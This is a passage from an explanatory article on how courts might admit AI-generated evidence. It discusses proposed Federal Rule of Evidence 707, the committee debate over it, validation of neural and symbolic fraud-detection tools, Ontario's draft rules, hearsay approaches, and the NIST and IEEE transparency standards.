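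Suppose the judge applies the rule to both tools, starting with their inputs. The network was trained on the records of large retailers, but this builder pays small subcontractors in round sums. The lawyer therefore needs to show that the network works for such firms. The symbolic tool has no training data, but it depends on the builder's own documents, and a bookkeeper who invented a supplier could also have invented a delivery record. With the trace, prosecutors at least know which delivery records to check with the warehouse.

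The judge then considers validation. The network's maker tested it on 400 fake and 2,600 genuine payments by other building firms. The network gave a probability below 5% to 12 of the fake payments (3%) and 2,340 of the genuine ones (90%), so a result that low was 30 times as common among genuine payments as among fake ones.

The maker knows about the 400 fakes only because somebody caught them. Fakes good enough to escape notice may be among the 2,600 "genuine" payments, and if the network called those genuine, its mistakes would count as correct answers. The lawyer also can't multiply 30 by itself for each of the 58 payments. If the bookkeeper used one method throughout, and that method causes the network to make a mistake, it could make the same mistake 58 times.

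The symbolic tool also needs testing. Anyone can read its rules, but they do not show how often a fraudster supplies all the right documents. The judge could accept the tool's finding that the documents match and still reject the conclusion that the payments were genuine.

Prosecutors need a record of the version of the rules that the first tool applied and the documents it read. For the network, they need the inputs and the exact weights. If the vendor retrains the network every month and keeps only the latest version, nobody can reproduce the 58 results.

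The tools differ most when the judge asks what the opponent knows about the process. For payment 17, the trace might list purchase order 208, a delivery on 3 May and an invoice for $4,800. A human accountant's report would contain much the same. An expert on the network could describe its training but probably could not say why it assigned 2% to payment 17.

Under the redraft, the judge would probably exclude the network's results if the office assistant were the only witness. She might admit them if an expert described the training and presented good tests on similar firms. The symbolic tool would be easier to use in court, because the lawyer can show the jury the orders, delivery records and invoices and may not need the tool's conclusion. The network doesn't identify any such documents, so its result depends entirely on its track record.

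### Whether federal courts need the rule

The American Bar Association opposes Rule 707 as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative on the committee, said in May that the department would also rather have no Rule 707. She argued that judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties examine witnesses and present evidence.

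A careful judge could do that, but Rule 611 does not specify what the party offering the output has to prove, and another judge might not ask for an expert. Roth answered the charge of redundancy with the example of Cellebrite, software that police use to extract data from phones. It can also analyse the data, for instance to identify somebody's most important contacts. Roth said that under the present rules a judge could admit such an analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

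Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, made a useful distinction between copying a phone's contents and analyzing them with AI. A plain copy may need no expert. If investigators feed the copy into an AI tool that looks for patterns or infers relationships, they are using the tool to do an analyst's work and should have to show that it does the work reliably. This distinction addresses much of the complaint that the rule is too broad, though Shapiro pointed out that many technologies used in court combine AI with something else.

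The department also believes the problem has not yet arisen. Owens replied that defenders already see AI output offered without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association agreed that this happens, especially in criminal cases. Prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it, so neither side is a neutral source on how common it is.

A survey of judges has not settled the question. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed all federal trial judges for the committee, and 931 (45%) responded. But according to the minutes in Furman's report, the survey concerned challenges to fabricated evidence. The minutes contain no comparable count of cases in which a party openly offered AI output without an expert. Such a count would be hard to make, because if the opposing lawyer doesn't know enough to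 object, the judge may never write a ruling.

Other critics accept that courts need a rule but want a different one. A submission in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argues that readers should not have to translate language designed for human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". The checklist in the note shows that this translation is possible, and also that judges will need it. The committee replied that separate standards would be confusing, because the same output would face a different test depending on whether an expert presented it.

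The argument over experts is partly about money. If the rule always required an expert, a defendant who could not afford one would lose evidence in her favour, even from a program that had passed excellent independent tests. If it did not, a richer party could present a polished report and leave her to find an expert to attack it. The redraft's exception for other proof helps a defendant who wants to use such evidence but does little for one who has to challenge it.

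The rule also has firm supporters, including the American College of Trial Lawyers. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, so parties should not be able to use it to avoid the safeguards for experts. This is the best argument for the rule, and it does not depend on how often parties have already avoided the safeguards this way.

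The committee agreed that the redraft had changed too much to go forward without another round of public comment, but it did not ask for one. It decided unanimously to discuss the draft with technical experts and litigators in the autumn. Members particularly wanted advice on how to define AI and how a party could prove that an AI's conclusions are reliable. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect.

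The committee scheduled that meeting for 15 October 2026 in Boston. Before it, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that speaks for corporate defendants and their lawyers, proposed questions in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, which treats the need for any rule as still open. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes a project stalled by disputes over definitions and burdens on litigators, with officials "inching toward mothballing" it. The parent committee next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. For now Rule 707 is only a draft, so a federal judge who wants to apply its checklist has to find authority elsewhere.

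### Other proposed standards

Ontario may get a rule sooner. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent draft rules to the attorney general, with revised text expected in November 2026. When a party acknowledges that AI produced its evidence, a civil court could require that party to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. The drafters are especially concerned about unrepresentative samples and about bias that human rights law prohibits.

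The American redraft contains little about prompts, the instructions people type into a language model. Peter Lauwers, the appeal judge who chairs the Ontario committee, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues. Asking about the employee's *lack* of productivity instead may produce a materially different answer. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy and may be privileged, so the Ontario draft would not force the lawyer to disclose them. If she refuses, the judge may exclude the evidence.

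This would also matter for a hybrid system, because a loaded prompt could influence which facts the language model gives the solver, even if the solver's trace is flawless. The other side could test for this by running the model with a neutral prompt and comparing the two lists of facts.

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed in 2026 that courts treat AI statements as hearsay. Courts would then exclude an AI statement offered to prove its own truth unless a hearsay exception applied. This would reverse the approach in *Lizarraga-Tirado*. The federal committee, like Roth, considers hearsay law poorly suited to machines.

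Hearsay law could also be both too strict and too lax. It has an exception for routine business records, and once a party shows that a record qualifies, the opponent has to show that it is untrustworthy. If courts applied that exception to AI, a company could rely on its fraud-detection network's daily reports, and the customer would have to prove that the network was unreliable. Rule 707 would instead require the company to prove that the network was reliable.

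In criminal cases, by contrast, the effect might be severe. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert may not disclose an absent analyst's "testimonial" hearsay to the jury as the basis for his own opinion. Testimonial statements are, roughly, those made for use in a prosecution. Furman reports that most lower courts to consider the question think the decision also bars experts from relying on such statements. If a court treated AI output as testimonial hearsay, a prosecution expert might be unable to use it at all, however well validated the system was.

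A symbolic system would not necessarily avoid a hearsay objection. In the time-limit example, somebody typed in that the suspension lasted 14 months. A party that offers that line of the trace to prove how long the suspension lasted is relying on an ordinary human assertion made outside court. The trace makes the assertion easy to find, so the opponent can demand to question the person who made it or see the document it came from.

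The Forensic AI Evidence Standard concentrates on the work done before trial, and its pillars include disclosure and an audit trail. An audit trail differs from a trace because it might record who ran the program, which version they used and what inputs they gave it, without giving any reason for the result. Learned systems can also keep such records, as Vela and Pellicer's network-intrusion tool does. An expert could use these records to repeat a neural network's result, and they would also have helped the subpostmasters.

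Judges already have the 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which contains Baker and Hobart's guide to AI. The manual is advisory, so judges can use it without waiting for a new rule, but they can also ignore it. Baker and Hobart ask whether the record of a decision allows review and appeal, and a trace serves that purpose well. Their warning that parties will fight over training data applies mainly to systems that learn. The manual cannot close the gap in Rule 702, however, because a judge may not think to question a program's reliability if no expert appears and nobody objects.

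NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and that the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. Lawyers need the third principle most because it separates an accurate explanation from an accurate answer. A trace satisfies this principle for the steps the program performed, but a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, even if the answer is right.

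The fourth principle would be useful in court whichever system a party chose. A face-recognition network that rejected a badly blurred photograph would prevent arguments about a meaningless score. A rule system should likewise stop and refer the question to a person when a case depends on "good character", as the Nationality Act program could.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from a professional body for engineers, sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including expert advisers in litigation. The levels are set separately because a defendant and her software expert, for example, need different information. A high level would show that an expert can get certain information about a system, but it would not prove that the system was accurate or that its maker had read a statute correctly. Complying with either technical standard could help a party meet Rule 702, but the party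 would still need the evidence that the rule requires.

| Standard | What it asks for | Effect on the choice of system |
|---|---|---|
| Redraft of Rule 707 | Rule 702's four conditions, notice, and ordinarily an expert | Favours systems that people can explain, but good validation can save an opaque one |
| Ontario's draft rules | On the judge's demand, the system, training data, inputs, prompts and support for reliability | No stated preference, but a system that learns has more to disclose |
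| AI statements as hearsay | An exception to the hearsay rule | Depends more on the exception than on how the system reasons |
| Forensic AI Evidence Standard | Disclosure and an audit trail, among other things | Favours good record-keeping, which either kind of system can have |
| *Reference Manual* | Judges' own questions about the system, its data and the human role | A trace makes some of the questions easier to answer |
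| NIST's four principles | Understandable and accurate explanations, and respect for the system's limits | Favours faithful traces over unverified post-hoc explanations |
| IEEE 7001 | Measurable transparency for each group of people | Depends on the level a system reaches for experts in litigation |
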